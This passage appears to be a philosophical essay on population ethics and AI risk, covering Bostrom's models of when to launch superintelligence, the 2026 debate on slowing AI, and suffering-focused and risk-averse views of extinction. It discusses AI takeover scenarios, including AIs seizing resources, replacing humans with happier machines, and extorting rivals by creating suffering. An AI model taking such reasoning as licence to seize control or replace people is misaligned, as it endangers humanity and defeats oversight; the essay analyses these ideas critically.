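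Uncertainty causes more trouble, because nobody can know in advance that a future person's life will be good. Thomas imagines creating Eve on the toss of a coin. Her welfare will be 100 if the coin lands heads or tails, and −1 if it lands on its edge. A rule that minimises expected harm forbids creating her, since only existence could harm her. Any child has some chance of a bad life, so the rule forbids having children at all. If we instead compare people's expected welfare and treat non-existence as zero, we seem to wrong every happy person we fail to create, which leads back towards the total view.

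Thomas suggests a principle between these extremes. Creating additional people is permissible but not required if every one would have a good life in expectation, and we ought not to create them if every one would have a bad life in expectation. Suppose a billion future people each have a 99% chance of a welfare of 50 and a 1% chance of −50. Each has an expected welfare of 49, so the principle permits creating them, even though about ten million will be miserable. Someone who cares about how many people end up miserable may find that hard to accept. The principle also doesn't cover cases where some future beings have bad prospects from the start and others have good ones. Mogensen mentions the worry that people might treat conscious machines mainly as tools, as they now treat many animals.

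In Thornley's classification of person-affecting views, "very hard" views still favor an empty future, because they never permit us to create happy people if this also involves creating miserable ones. "Hard" views permit it when the happy lives are good enough, but forbid harming existing people in order to create new ones. "Soft" views can permit that harm as well. Hard and soft views avoid favoring an empty future by letting happy lives make up for miserable ones, which fits awkwardly with the thought that happy lives count for nothing. Greaves finds so many difficulties of this kind that she doubts any coherent person-affecting axiology exists. These difficulties are a reason to give such views less credence, although the total view has repugnant implications of its own.

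On most person-affecting views, it would still be bad for an AI to kill everyone, because the deaths of people alive today count. The exceptions are views on which future misery outweighs those deaths, and views on which neutral lives cancel the benefit of preventing those deaths. But the loss is much smaller if possible future people do not count, because it includes the lives of roughly one generation rather than all the lives that humanity's future might contain. Even preventing a catastrophe that was otherwise certain would be worth at most 8.2 billion lives, or $41 trillion at $5,000 per life. That would justify enormous spending if the danger were close and the remedy worked, but work on a small or distant risk would have to compete with malaria prevention for funding.

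## Existing people: the risk of building superintelligence against the cost of delay

Funding safety research is one way to reduce the risk of an AI catastrophe. The most direct way is for governments and companies to slow or stop AI development. But if advanced AI could cure diseases and reverse ageing, some people alive today would die because of the delay. On a person-affecting view that counts only existing people, we should weigh those deaths against the deaths that AI might cause.

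Bostrom (2026) works through this calculation in the working paper *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. Although he devised maxipok and has long argued for reducing existential risk, he finds that existing people could often gain by accepting a high risk of extinction. On the view he examines, an AI catastrophe would be bad because it would kill everyone who counts, but a long delay can be bad too. Premise 4 of the robustness argument, that protective measures require little sacrifice on any plausible theory, may therefore be false of delay, the most direct measure available.

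### Launching now or never

Bostrom compares humanity deciding whether to build superintelligence to a patient with severe heart disease deciding whether to have a dangerous operation. He rejects the common comparison to Russian roulette because someone who declines to play is safe, while everyone now alive will die anyway if nothing changes, most of them within a few decades.

His simplest model has two options, launching superintelligence immediately or never launching it. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left, which is roughly the difference between global life expectancy (73) and the median age (a little over 30). With it, he supposes that medicine could keep everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, or about 0.07% a year. At that constant rate, people would live for another 1,400 years on average. If *x* is the chance that the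 launch kills everyone at once, launching raises life expectancy when

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true whenever *x* is below about 97%.

The general condition also allows for changes in the quality of life:

*x* < 1 − (*q*<sub>0</sub>*m*<sub>1</sub>)/(*q*<sub>1</sub>*m*<sub>0</sub>)

Here *m*<sub>0</sub> is the yearly death rate without superintelligence, and *m*<sub>1</sub> is the rate after a successful launch. The quality of a year of life is *q*<sub>0</sub> before the launch and *q*<sub>1</sub> after it. In the example, *m*<sub>0</sub> is 1/40, *m*<sub>1</sub> is 1/1,400, and *q*<sub>0</sub> equals *q*<sub>1</sub>.

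The threshold depends heavily on how much longer people would live. If a successful launch gave them 60 years instead of 1,400, launching would raise life expectancy only if the risk were below 33%. If life also became twice as good, the threshold would be 67%.

### How long to wait

A patient who needs an operation may still do well to wait for a better surgeon. In Bostrom's second model, safety work removes a fixed share of the remaining risk each year. If the risk today is *p*<sub>0</sub>, the risk after *t* years is

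*P*(*t*) = *p*<sub>0</sub>*e*<sup>−*rt*</sup>,

where *r* is the rate of safety progress. A person's expected remaining years, if the launch happens at time *t*, are

*E*(*t*) = (1 − *e*<sup>−*m*<sub>0</sub>*t*</sup>)/*m*<sub>0</sub> + *e*<sup>−*m*<sub>0</sub>*t*</sup>(1 − *P*(*t*))/*m*<sub>1</sub>.

The first term is the time she can expect to live before the launch. The second multiplies her chance of still being alive at the launch by the chance that it succeeds and by the 1,400 years that follow. Setting the derivative to zero and rearranging shows that the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to

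*P*\* = (*m*<sub>0</sub> − *m*<sub>1</sub>)/(*m*<sub>0</sub> + *r*).

If the risk is already lower than this, waiting only leads to more deaths. The table gives some of Bostrom's results, with *P*\* in the last column.

| Share of risk removed each year | Starting risk 5% | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 80% | Launch when risk reaches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 97% |
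| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years | 69% |
| 10% | Launch now | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 19% |
| 50% | 6.8 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 3% |
| 90% | 8.2 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 1% |

Long delays make sense only when the risk is high and safety work progresses at a moderate pace. If progress is very fast, the risk soon becomes small, and if it is very slow, people die waiting for little improvement. As the last column shows, when safety work removes 10% of the risk each year, existing people do best to launch once the chance of killing everyone has fallen to 19%, even if it began at 80% and they could keep waiting.

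### What a year's delay costs

A simpler calculation gives a rough check on these results. About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year, which is 0.76% of the world's population. If superintelligence would have prevented all these deaths, a year's delay would have to lower the chance that AI kills everyone by about 0.8 percentage points to break even. Safety work in that year would have to remove about a thirteenth of the risk if it is now 10%, or about three-quarters if it is 1%.

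This check counts deaths and ignores how many years each person loses. An 85-year-old who dies during the delay loses centuries if superintelligence would have made her young again, but perhaps only a year or two if it would have cured one of her illnesses. The average victim of a catastrophe loses decades either way, so smaller medical gains make a delay easier to justify.

The check also assumes that the launch would have succeeded. If the launch had a 50% chance of killing everyone, people who die during the delay would lose only half as much expected benefit, and the break-even reduction would fall to about 0.4 points. But the check understates the harm of delay in other ways. It leaves out the illness and poverty people would suffer while they waited, and the chance that they would die in a war or pandemic that superintelligence could have prevented. Even if new treatments took ten years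 to arrive after the launch, postponing the launch by a year would still postpone them by a year.

The biggest omission is future generations. With Bostrom's earlier figure of 10<sup>16</sup> future lives, a delay that led to 62 million deaths would break even on the total view if it lowered the risk of extinction by one in 160 million. The person-affecting view requires a reduction more than a million times larger.

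The rough check also points to a weakness in the timing model. A constant death rate of 2.5% a year gives the right average of 40 remaining years, but it implies about 205 million deaths in the first year, more than three times the real number. Most people now alive are fairly young and will die decades from now. With the real rate of 0.76% in the same formula, and safety work removing 10% of the risk each year, the risk at which to launch falls from 19% to 6%. Someone facing a 20% risk should then wait about eleven years instead of eight months. Eleven years is somewhat too long, because the death rate among people now alive will rise as they age. Still, some of the short delays in the table depend on the simplifying assumption of a constant 2.5% death rate.

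### Distant years, long lives and the worst off

The simple model gives a year of life in the 3400s the same weight as next year. Bostrom also tries discounting, which gives later years less weight. At a discount rate of 3% a year, 1,400 expected years are worth about as much as 33 undiscounted ones, and the 40 years expected without superintelligence are worth about 18. If the choice is between building superintelligence now and never building it, the highest risk worth taking then falls from 97% to 44%.

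Bostrom next supposes that life after a successful launch is twice as good, which favours an earlier launch. Finally, he allows for diminishing returns, so that ten more years matter less to someone who will live for centuries than to someone who will die at 30. Few people would accept a coin toss between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying immediately. His main version values a lifespan in proportion to its length to the power of 0.74, which makes a life twice as long about 1.67 times as valuable. The table shows how each added assumption changes the best delay when safety work removes 10% of the risk each year.

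| Assumptions | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| All years count equally | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| With a 3% discount rate | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
| Life after launch also twice as good | Launch now | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
| Diminishing returns as well | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

The changes are modest, but the last row takes estimates from health economics of how people value longer lives and extrapolates them a long way, to lives of 1,400 years.

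Giving priority to the worse off usually favours speed. People who are old, sick or poor have less to lose from a failed launch, and many would not live to see a safer one. Bostrom argues that people in poor countries have fewer years left on average than people in rich countries, even though their populations are younger. So a prioritarian would probably want superintelligence sooner than someone who weighs everybody's interests equally.

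An exception is the view, held by some people, that dying before about 70 is a misfortune but living far beyond it adds little. On this view, which Bostrom calls the "full cup" stance, young people have a lot to lose from an early launch and old people have little to gain, so the best delay is much longer. Bostrom thinks the stance confuses old age with the illness and loneliness that often come with it. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year of life for excellent health. The study is good evidence that old people value their lives, but it is little help in estimating how much anyone would risk for another thousand years.

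### Growth against existential risk

The economist Charles Jones studied a similar trade-off in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), with faster economic growth as the main benefit. In his model, a planner decides how long to run an AI that speeds up growth but has a constant chance each year of causing extinction. Bostrom summarises the results as showing that the best length of time depends heavily on how quickly extra consumption becomes less valuable as people consume more, and that the planner should tolerate much more risk if the AI lowers death rates.

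An example shows why diminishing returns to consumption matter so much here. Suppose each year of running the AI raises everyone's consumption by 10% and carries a 1% chance of extinction. Suppose also that a year of life is now worth six times a person's annual consumption. This multiple rises as people grow richer, because extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose by dying. The planner should stop running the AI when the multiple reaches ten, since a 10% gain in consumption is then worth no more than avoiding a 1% chance of extinction.

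If each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to wellbeing, the multiple reaches ten after 40 years, by which time the accumulated chance of extinction is 33%. If the value of an extra dollar falls with the square of consumption, the planner should stop after four and a half years, at an accumulated risk of about 4%. Extra years of healthy life may lose value much more slowly than extra money, so the case for accepting a high risk depends heavily on medical advances and is much weaker for someone who expects AI mainly to make people richer.

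### Moving fast, then pausing

Nobody can launch superintelligence today, and safety work may not advance at a steady rate. Bostrom's later models therefore separate the time before anyone can build superintelligence from a deliberate pause between building it and deploying it widely. He expects safety work to go fastest at the start of that pause, because researchers could test the actual system and use it to help with their research.

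In one scenario, the system is ready now. Safety work removes risk at a rate of 70% a year for the first 0.3 years, 25% a year for the next year, 5% a year for five more years and 2% a year after that. If the risk starts at 20%, the best pause is 1.3 years, which cuts the risk to about 10%. The best pause is 0.3 years if the risk starts at 5%, and 6.3 years if it starts at 80%. Each of these pauses ends exactly when the rate of progress drops, so the recommended lengths depend heavily on the assumed timing of those drops.

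In the model, existing people can also benefit from speeding up the earlier stage. Suppose that developers would normally need another five years, that safety work removes 5% of the risk a year in the meantime, and that the risk today is 20%. If developers could somehow build the system at once, existing people would do best if they did so and then paused for 1.3 years, launching 3.7 years earlier than they otherwise would. Bostrom sums up his conclusion as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should move quickly towards the capability and then be ready to pause briefly before full deployment.

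He would make the length of the pause depend on evidence. In another model, researchers test the system repeatedly, and developers launch sooner if it passes and later if it fails. The tests help only if the people in charge are willing to act on bad results.

He also lists many ways a pause could backfire. It could come too early and make people less willing to pause again. An exemption for national security could move the work into military programmes. Computing power could keep improving during the pause and cause a sudden, more dangerous leap in AI capabilities afterwards. A leading developer that uses its lead for extra precautions avoids many of these problems, because its pause ends when a competitor catches up. An international ban would be harder to escape but might become permanent, and the system needed to enforce it could become oppressive.

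### What the models leave out

In a note at the top of the web version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom advises readers not to fixate on the numbers. He had planned to analyse timing from an impersonal perspective too, which would include future generations, but set this aside and says he may never do it. The paper states that its analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. When a reader objected to the 97% figure, Bostrom replied that it would be highly misleading to call such a risk acceptable. The simple model shows only that launching would raise life expectancy under the stated assumptions.

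These caveats did not satisfy the mathematician Olle Häggström. In *Full speed ahead!*, he calls the restriction to existing people a "deniability clause" that lets Bostrom present a case for speed and then disown it as just the result of a calculation. Häggström is 58, so by Bostrom's reckoning he should have more to gain from an early launch than most people, but he finds Bostrom's paper reckless.

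His most important objection is about consent. He thinks requiring everyone's agreement may be too much to ask, since it would amount to a ban, but he wants a solid majority of the world's population to consent before anyone builds superintelligence. Bostrom's paper does not discuss consent. Given the comparison with surgery, this is a serious gap, because a surgeon may not operate on a competent patient who refuses, however many years the operation would add to her life.

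Häggström also objects that the calculation measures people's wellbeing and gives little weight to what they want. He guesses that most people would not accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 in exchange for living to 1,000. In online discussions of the paper, other readers made the related point that existing people want their children to have good lives, and many want humanity to survive after they are gone. These wishes can count on a person-affecting view because the people who have them are alive now.

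Bostrom had addressed the wish about children in the paper. A grandmother may favour delay for her grandchildren's sake, but they may favour speed for her sake, so he expected the two effects to roughly cancel out. He thought the wish for the world not to end needed a separate analysis.

Even a fairly weak wish of this kind could change the results a great deal. Suppose the risk starts at 50% and safety work removes 5% of the remaining risk each year. In the basic timing model, it is best to launch after about nine years, when the risk is 32% and life expectancy is 774 years. If existing people would give up a tenth of that life expectancy for humanity's future, they could wait about 22 years, by which time the risk would have halved to 16%.

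One reader compared two deals. In the first, there is a 97% chance that everyone dies and a 3% chance that everyone lives for 1,400 years. In the second, 97% of people certainly die and the remaining 3% live for 1,400 years. The simple model scores both deals the same, but most people would find the second monstrous, and the first is arguably worse because it would probably end humanity. Bostrom replied that actively killing people may differ morally from letting technology progress, and that the second deal is far more unequal. Both replies seem reasonable, but they rely on considerations that the model omits. The first reply is also less useful for defending the companies that would build the system themselves.

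Several readers doubted that a successful launch would lead so reliably to long lives. In the model, everybody gets the same 1,400 years, but the people in control of a superintelligence might not share its benefits. If only 10% of people received the longer lives and everyone else kept their 40 years, average life expectancy would rise only if the risk were below 77%. If only 1% received them, the threshold would be about 25%, and nearly everyone would face the risk without gaining a longer life. The basic models also treat every failure as death, whereas some readers feared that people could survive under AI or human rulers in conditions worse than death.

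Others argued that medicine might extend lives without superintelligence. Bostrom agreed that this would be a good reason to wait longer. In the paper he imagines people becoming confident that age-related decline will slow by 90% within five years. Fifty years of further safety work would then harm existing people less than ten years of waiting does at today's death rates. But he thinks longevity research has been slow, and he doesn't estimate how likely such a breakthrough is. The missing estimate leaves a large gap in an argument that relies on how much waiting harms existing people.

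Some critics thought the person-affecting view too implausible to be worth modelling. Bostrom answered that he doesn't endorse it as the whole truth, but that it could be part of a more complex view or one faction in a moral parliament. Including it in this way weakens the agreement between moral views that the robustness argument relies on. Delegates who care only about existing people would readily support research that makes AI safer without slowing it down, but they might vote against a long pause that the total view's delegates strongly favoured.

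In *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, Binder (2021) finds a similar split between humanity's interests and those of individuals. His model compares the risk of launching superintelligence with the other dangers humanity faces while it waits. He was surprised by how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and people who care only about their own survival should accept even more risk. He therefore warns that spreading safety techniques may not always reduce existential risk. If a technique makes a launch safe enough for selfish developers but not for humanity, those developers may launch when they would otherwise have waited.

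### The 2026 debate about slowing down

In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called for slower AI progress. According to Gan's summary in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), Amodei argues that slowing capability gains could provide a year or two for alignment research, testing and learning what happens inside AI models. Häggström had earlier feared that Bostrom's paper would encourage Amodei to press ahead.

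By the rough check, a two-year delay would have to lower the risk by about 1.5 percentage points to benefit existing people. That seems a modest reduction if the risk is 20%, but it is impossible if the risk is 1%. So a person-affecting view can support Amodei's proposal, and a year or two is well within the range of optimal delays in Bostrom's models. Whether the view does support the proposal depends on how dangerous AI is and how much researchers would achieve during the delay.

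Gan tries to quantify this with a model that uses judgements from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In the model, a company divides its computing power among customers, capability research and safety research. If it develops AI at full speed, the chance of irreversibly losing control of AI is 75%. Under one policy, the company first puts all its computing power into safety research and then develops its systems along the original path, reaching each milestone no more than a year late. The chance of catastrophe falls to 8%, and customers lose 13% of the value they would have received from AI services over five years.

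A fall of 67 points is nearly ninety times the break-even figure for a year. Even if losing control killed only half of humanity, existing people would gain a great deal from the delay. But the 75% comes from a worked example, and Gan stresses that nobody has measured how much protection a month of safety research provides. If the research achieved very little, keeping the risk low would take years of delay instead of months, and existing people would have much more reason to object.

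Bostrom and Gan also disagree about when to slow down. Bostrom wants most of the pause to come after developers have built the system, when he expects safety work to be most productive. Gan allows that later research may achieve more, but points out that a late pause cannot undo the dangers people have already faced from earlier systems. He also reports Amodei's view that researchers can already get much more safety work done with current models than they could a few years earlier. If Amodei is right, there is less to gain from rushing towards a more powerful system before taking precautions.

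Competition may limit how long the leading country can delay. The AI Futures Project estimates that if the leader's progress stopped, its closest rival would need about a year to catch up. The group also suggests capping the existential risk that each leading company may create, for example at 1% a month. If the catastrophe killed everyone, one company at that limit would cause 82 million expected deaths a month, compared with about five million deaths from all causes in an ordinary month. At that level of danger, even someone who counts only existing people has a strong reason to slow down, provided that the extra time makes AI safer.

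## Suffering-focused and risk-averse views: when human survival looks like a bad gamble

On most person-affecting views, it would be bad for AI to kill everyone because people alive today would lose years of life. But if humanity survives, there will be more suffering as well as more happiness, and someone who cares much more about suffering may think that future would be worse than none. People who weigh happiness and suffering equally can reach the same conclusion if they are averse to risk, or if they think there is a limit to how good the future could be but none to how bad.

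These views cast doubt on premise 1 of the robustness argument because they imply that preventing extinction may not be good at all. They concern which outcomes are better and leave open what anyone may do to bring those outcomes about.

### How much suffering happiness can outweigh

The most extreme suffering-focused view is negative utilitarianism, which ranks an outcome with less suffering above one with more, however much happiness each contains. Mogensen connects it with Karl Popper's remark that "pain cannot be outweighed by pleasure", although Popper later rejected this reading.

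The standard objection comes from R. N. Smart, who in 1958 imagined a weapon that could kill every human being instantly and painlessly. Everyone would suffer at least a little if they lived on, so negative utilitarianism seems to imply that their deaths would be an improvement. Mogensen points out that this leaves out animals. The death of every human might raise or lower the suffering of other species, so the view clearly favours extinction only if it includes all beings that can suffer. A negative utilitarian could therefore rank an AI catastrophe that killed only people very differently from one that also ended animal life.

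Mogensen says that few contemporary philosophers take negative utilitarianism seriously. The Center for Reducing Suffering disputes that it has no academic support and lists several academics who have held it or a similar view, including J. W. N. Watkins, who called himself "sort of negative utilitarian." In *Exit Duty Generator*, Häyry (2023) tries to repair the view by basing value on needs instead of pleasure and pain, to avoid a duty to end all sentient life.

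A less extreme position is that happiness can outweigh most suffering but not the worst. On this view, some lives are so terrible that adding even one of them makes the world worse, however many happy lives come with it. Mogensen (2022), in *The weight of suffering*, shows that this conclusion follows from two premises that many people find plausible:

1. Some number of tortured lives, say ten billion, would be worse than any number of lives that fall just short of being worth living.
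2. However many happy lives we add to the world, the addition makes it worse if enough lives that are not worth living come with them.

The first premise implies that a single tortured life is worse than any number of slightly bad lives. If one tortured life were no worse than a million slightly bad lives, then ten billion tortured lives would be no worse than ten billion times a million slightly bad ones, which contradicts the premise. The same reasoning works for any number in place of a million. By the second premise, enough slightly bad lives outweigh any population of happy ones. One tortured life is worse than all those slightly bad lives, so it also outweighs any population of happy ones.

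The argument also assumes that we can compare any two populations, that "at least as good as" is transitive, and that the ranking doesn't depend on people the choice doesn't affect. Mogensen doesn't endorse the conclusion, but he thinks it is hard to avoid without accepting something else unattractive. Anyone who rejects the second premise, for example, must accept that some lives are good enough to justify any number of lives slightly worse than nothing.

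People sometimes defend the conclusion with Ursula Le Guin's story of Omelas, a joyful city whose happiness depends on the misery of one neglected child. Mogensen attributes readers' sympathy for the citizens who leave to the wrong the city does to the child. He changes the story so that the child lives in a distant country and her misery contributes nothing to the city's happiness, but rescuing her would destroy the city. He doesn't have the same reaction to this version. This seems a good reason not to rest the conclusion on Omelas, though the argument from the two premises doesn't need the story.

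The view doesn't have to imply that extinction would be better, since we could set the threshold for an unbearable life so low that perhaps nobody will ever live one. But if the future could contain 10<sup>16</sup> people, the threshold would have to be extraordinarily low for us to expect no such lives.

### A gamble on survival

Many people hold a milder view, that happiness can outweigh any amount of suffering but suffering counts for more. Suppose that if humanity survives, there is a 90% chance of a future with 100 units of happiness and 10 of suffering, and a 10% chance of one with 10 units of happiness and 100 of suffering. Expected happiness is 90 + 1 = 91, and expected suffering is 9 + 10 = 19. If a unit of suffering counts *w* times as much as a unit of happiness, survival is worth

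91 − 19*w*.

To isolate the value of the future, we can set the value of extinction at zero, ignoring the harm to people alive today and the fate of other animals. Extinction is then better than survival if *w* is above about 4.8.

| Weight on suffering | Value of survival |
|---|---|
| 1 | 72 |
| 4 | 15 |
| 5 | −4 |
| 10 | −99 |
| 100 | −1,809 |

Making the bad future less likely helps only up to a point. If its probability fell from 10% to 1%, the break-even weight would rise to about 9.1. If the bad future were impossible, the break-even weight would still be only 10, because even the good future contains some suffering. Someone who gives suffering a weight above 10 would see no value in survival unless the good future became better.

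Lukas Gloor, whose criticism of option value came up earlier, expects a better balance of happiness to suffering than the one in this example. He guesses that preventing bad futures would become a person's main concern only if she considered preventing extreme suffering 100 or perhaps 1,000 times as important as creating the best possible happiness. But he stresses that happiness and suffering have no natural units, so such a weight means little until we specify which experiences it compares.

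People disagree even about how well existing animals are doing. *The world destruction argument* (Knutsson, 2019), which defends negative utilitarianism against Smart's objection, cites two experts who rated the lives of American farm animals on a scale from −10 to 10. For chickens raised for meat, one gave a score of 3 and the other −8. If informed people disagree this much about chickens, precise welfare estimates for minds that don't exist yet deserve little trust.

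### Benatar's argument against new lives

David Benatar thinks it would be better if there were no more people, but his argument doesn't need to give suffering any particular weight. If a person never exists, he thinks, the absence of her pain is good even though nobody enjoys that absence, while the absence of her pleasure isn't bad because nobody misses out on it. Coming into existence therefore has disadvantages compared with never existing, but no advantages. Since every life includes some pain, he concludes that it is always better never to exist.

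Mogensen argues that even if we grant Benatar those claims, the conclusion doesn't follow, for much the same reason that the procreation asymmetry doesn't favour an empty future. Benatar accepts that a life with some pleasure and no pain would be no worse than never existing. But a life with a little pain and much more pleasure seems better than that painless life, so it can't be worse than never existing either. To resist this, Benatar would apparently have to deny that accepting some pain in exchange for greater happiness can ever make a life better.

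Benatar's argument is also about starting lives, not ending them, so someone who accepts it can still think that an AI that killed everyone would greatly harm its victims. She would see the absence of later generations as a good effect, and would have to weigh it against those deaths.

### Aversion to risk

Many people prefer a safe option to a gamble with a slightly higher average payoff. In *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, Pettigrew (2022) applies this attitude to the future of humanity. He assumes a total view on which only human pleasure and pain count, and count equally, but questions the rule that we should maximise expected value.

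In his illustration, a birdwatcher can visit a reserve where she is sure to see 49 new species, or one where she has an even chance of seeing 100 or none. The gamble offers 50 on average, but choosing the 49 seems perfectly rational even if each new species would give her the same pleasure. The philosopher Lara Buchak's theory of risk-weighted expected utility allows for this. With two possible outcomes, an option is worth

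worst outcome + *R*(*p*) × (best outcome − worst outcome),

where *p* is the probability of the best outcome and *R* represents the person's attitude to risk. If *R*(*p*) = *p*, the formula gives ordinary expected value. Pettigrew uses *R*(*p*) = *p*<sup>*k*</sup>, with *k* above 1 for someone who is averse to risk. When *k* is 1.5, an even chance of seeing 100 species is worth about as much as the certainty of seeing 35.

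He then considers four futures. Value is measured in years of extremely happy life, and the last column gives each future's weight in the calculation when *k* is 1.5.

| Future | Value | Probability | Risk-averse weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 10<sup>19</sup> | 1 in 100,000 | About 1 in 32 million |
| Long but mediocre, or happy but shorter | 10<sup>11</sup> | About 99% | About 98.5% |
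| Extinction within a century | 10<sup>4</sup> | 1% | About 1.5% |
| Long and miserable | −10<sup>19</sup> | 1 in 10 million | About 1 in 7 million |

In an ordinary expected-value calculation, the long happy future counts a hundred times as much as the miserable one, because it is a hundred times as likely. For the risk-averse person, the miserable future counts nearly five times as much as the happy one. A donation that lowers the risk of extinction by one in 100,000 makes all three futures in which humanity survives slightly more likely. This adds about a billion years of happy life in expectation, but the risk-averse person should think it makes things worse. Pettigrew concludes that the risk-averse person should prefer a charity that works towards a peaceful end for humanity.

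This verdict holds for any initial probability of extinction, but it depends on other numbers. If the miserable future had a probability of one in 25 million instead of one in ten million, a person with a *k* of 1.5 should prefer survival. They should also prefer survival if the happy future were three times as good as Pettigrew assumes, perhaps because art and science have value beyond the pleasure they give. A slightly more risk-averse person, with a *k* of 1.6, would still favour extinction even if the happy future were eight times as good.

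Pettigrew also argues that people who aren't averse to risk should reach the same verdict, because the choice affects others who are. He imagines that the leader of eight roped climbers must decide whether to attempt a dangerous section and can't consult the group first. She knows five would go on and three would turn back. Pettigrew thinks she should turn back, because a decision that could seriously harm people should give extra weight to the more cautious among them. Most people are averse to risk, and he expects future people to be too.

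Mogensen replies that the leader may well have a duty to turn back out of respect for her companions' wishes, but that this duty concerns how to treat people and doesn't affect which outcomes are better. Someone who cares only about how good the outcome is doesn't have to defer to other people's attitudes to risk. It is also unclear how to defer to people who may never exist. If a person exists in only some possible futures, she has no welfare level in the others, so we can't calculate what the gamble is worth to her.

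This reply doesn't answer Pettigrew's argument for people who are themselves averse to risk, but Mogensen has two further objections. One is that extinction may not be the safe option Pettigrew takes it to be. If AI caused it, the AI might take over our part of the universe, and its values may be much harder to predict than ours. A risk-averse person might then have reason to favour human survival.

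The other objection is that risk aversion can matter less once you count welfare in the rest of the universe. Suppose you must choose between adding 2 units of welfare for certain and an even chance of adding 1 or 4. With *k* at 2, the gamble is worth 1 + 0.25 × 3 = 1.75, so the certain 2 is better. Now suppose you don't know how much welfare exists elsewhere, and think there is a 20% chance that it is 0, a 60% chance that it is 5 and a 20% chance that it is 10. When you include this in the totals, the gamble is worth 5.57 and the safe option 5.4. The safe option loses much of its advantage because it no longer leads to a certain total.

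Mogensen applies this to Pettigrew's futures. He supposes a 60% chance that there is no life elsewhere, a 20% chance that life elsewhere has a total welfare of 10<sup>25</sup> and a 20% chance that its total welfare is −10<sup>25</sup>. Survival is then better for whole-number values of *k* as high as 21. On the theory Pettigrew uses, whether human extinction would be good can depend on the welfare of aliens we can't affect, which seems odd. Pettigrew is agnostic about what to conclude, and expects many readers to take his result as a reason to reject the total view or consequentialism.

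### Limited goodness and unlimited badness

Someone may also think survival is a bad gamble because there is less to gain than to lose. MacAskill and Assadi describe this possibility in *Beyond Existential Risk*, where they imagine a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people at a time live free and wonderfully happy lives. Most people wouldn't give it up for a 0.1% chance of something better and a 99.9% chance of painless extinction. One explanation is that value has an upper limit and this utopia is close to it.

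A similar limit on badness is much harder to believe. Suppose the solar system were full of beings in agony, and a technology would either end their suffering or multiply their number by ten. If ten times as much agony is ten times as bad, the technology would need more than a 90% chance of ending the suffering to be worth using. That seems roughly right, and it would be strange if additional victims stopped mattering once there were already very many.

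There are roughly 10<sup>22</sup> star systems within reach. If a utopia around one star is worth 1, and anything better is worth hardly more, the worst possible use of all those systems might be worth −10<sup>22</sup>. Let *p* be the probability that this happens if humanity survives, and suppose that every other future is a utopia. The expected value of survival is then

(1 − *p*) − *p* × 10<sup>22</sup>,

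which is negative as soon as *p* is more than about one in 10<sup>22</sup>. Nobody could justify confidence that the chance is smaller than that.

MacAskill and Assadi offer this as a reason to doubt that value has such a limit, not as a case for extinction. An upper limit is appealing partly because it stops tiny chances of enormous rewards from dominating our decisions. But if only goodness has a limit, tiny chances of enormous harm still dominate them. Someone attracted to the limit for that reason should be just as suspicious of a conclusion that rests on a probability of one in 10<sup>22</sup>.

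### Do these views recommend killing everyone?

Critics of negative utilitarianism usually go further than Smart's point about which outcome is better, and say the theory makes it right, or even a duty, to kill everyone. Knutsson calls this the world-destruction argument and replies that traditional utilitarianism, which gives happiness and suffering equal weight, is at least as vulnerable to it.

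He considers a paradise in which everybody is happy apart from some mild and brief suffering. A negative utilitarian who judges acts only by their results must say that it would be right to kill everyone there painlessly. In a second paradise, there is no suffering at all, but someone could kill everyone and replace them with slightly happier beings, such as sentient machines. A traditional utilitarian must say that this would be right. So if the first implication is a reason to reject negative utilitarianism, traditional utilitarianism should be rejected for the same kind of reason. An AI takeover by flourishing machines would be a replacement of this kind.

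Knutsson goes further and finds the traditional utilitarian's implication the more objectionable of the two. He argues that killing to prevent something worse is sometimes acceptable, as when a police officer shoots someone about to commit murder or a vet ends an injured animal's pain. Killing to make room for happier beings seems much harder to defend. But the officer shoots someone who threatens others, and the vet spares the animal its own pain, whereas most people in the paradise threaten nobody and want to live. His argument shows that both theories face the same kind of problem, but it doesn't show that either is acceptable.

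Someone can avoid both implications by treating these views only as rankings of outcomes. She might think that an empty world would be better but that killing people to bring it about is wrong, just as it is wrong for a doctor to kill one patient to save five. Gloor says that people who give priority to suffering should not increase the risk of extinction or sabotage others' efforts to prevent it. He wants them to look for cooperative ways to make the worst futures less likely.

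### Extinction compared with takeover

The word "catastrophe" again covers events that these views rank differently. Preventing extinction makes the future populated rather than empty, but preventing an AI takeover may only change who populates it, because AIs that seize power would probably use the resources that humans would have used.

In the earlier example, a future under human control contains 19 units of suffering in expectation. A strict negative utilitarian who compares it with an empty world will prefer the empty world. If she compares it with a future run by AI, she will prefer human control whenever the AI's future would contain more than 19 units of suffering. For someone who gives suffering a weight of *w*, and who expects the AI's future to contain *h* units of happiness, preventing the takeover is good if the AI's future would contain more than

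19 − (91 − *h*)/*w*

units of suffering. If the AI's future would contain no happiness, the threshold is 9.9 when *w* is 10 and about 18.1 when *w* is 100. As the weight on suffering increases, the lost human happiness matters less and the threshold approaches 19.

The threshold applies to expected suffering, so the chance that AI creates no minds that can feel also matters. If that chance were 50%, the strict negative utilitarian would favour prevention only if the cases where AI does create such minds contained more than 38 units of suffering on average.

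Gloor thinks an AI that didn't care about suffering could easily cause a great deal of it. It might build vast numbers of conscious workers or research assistants because they were useful. It might run detailed simulations of evolution, with all the pain that evolution involves. Conflict between powerful AIs could be worse, particularly if one threatened to create suffering to extort concessions from another. It is uncertain whether computer programs can suffer, but he thinks even a 5% chance would matter greatly at this scale.

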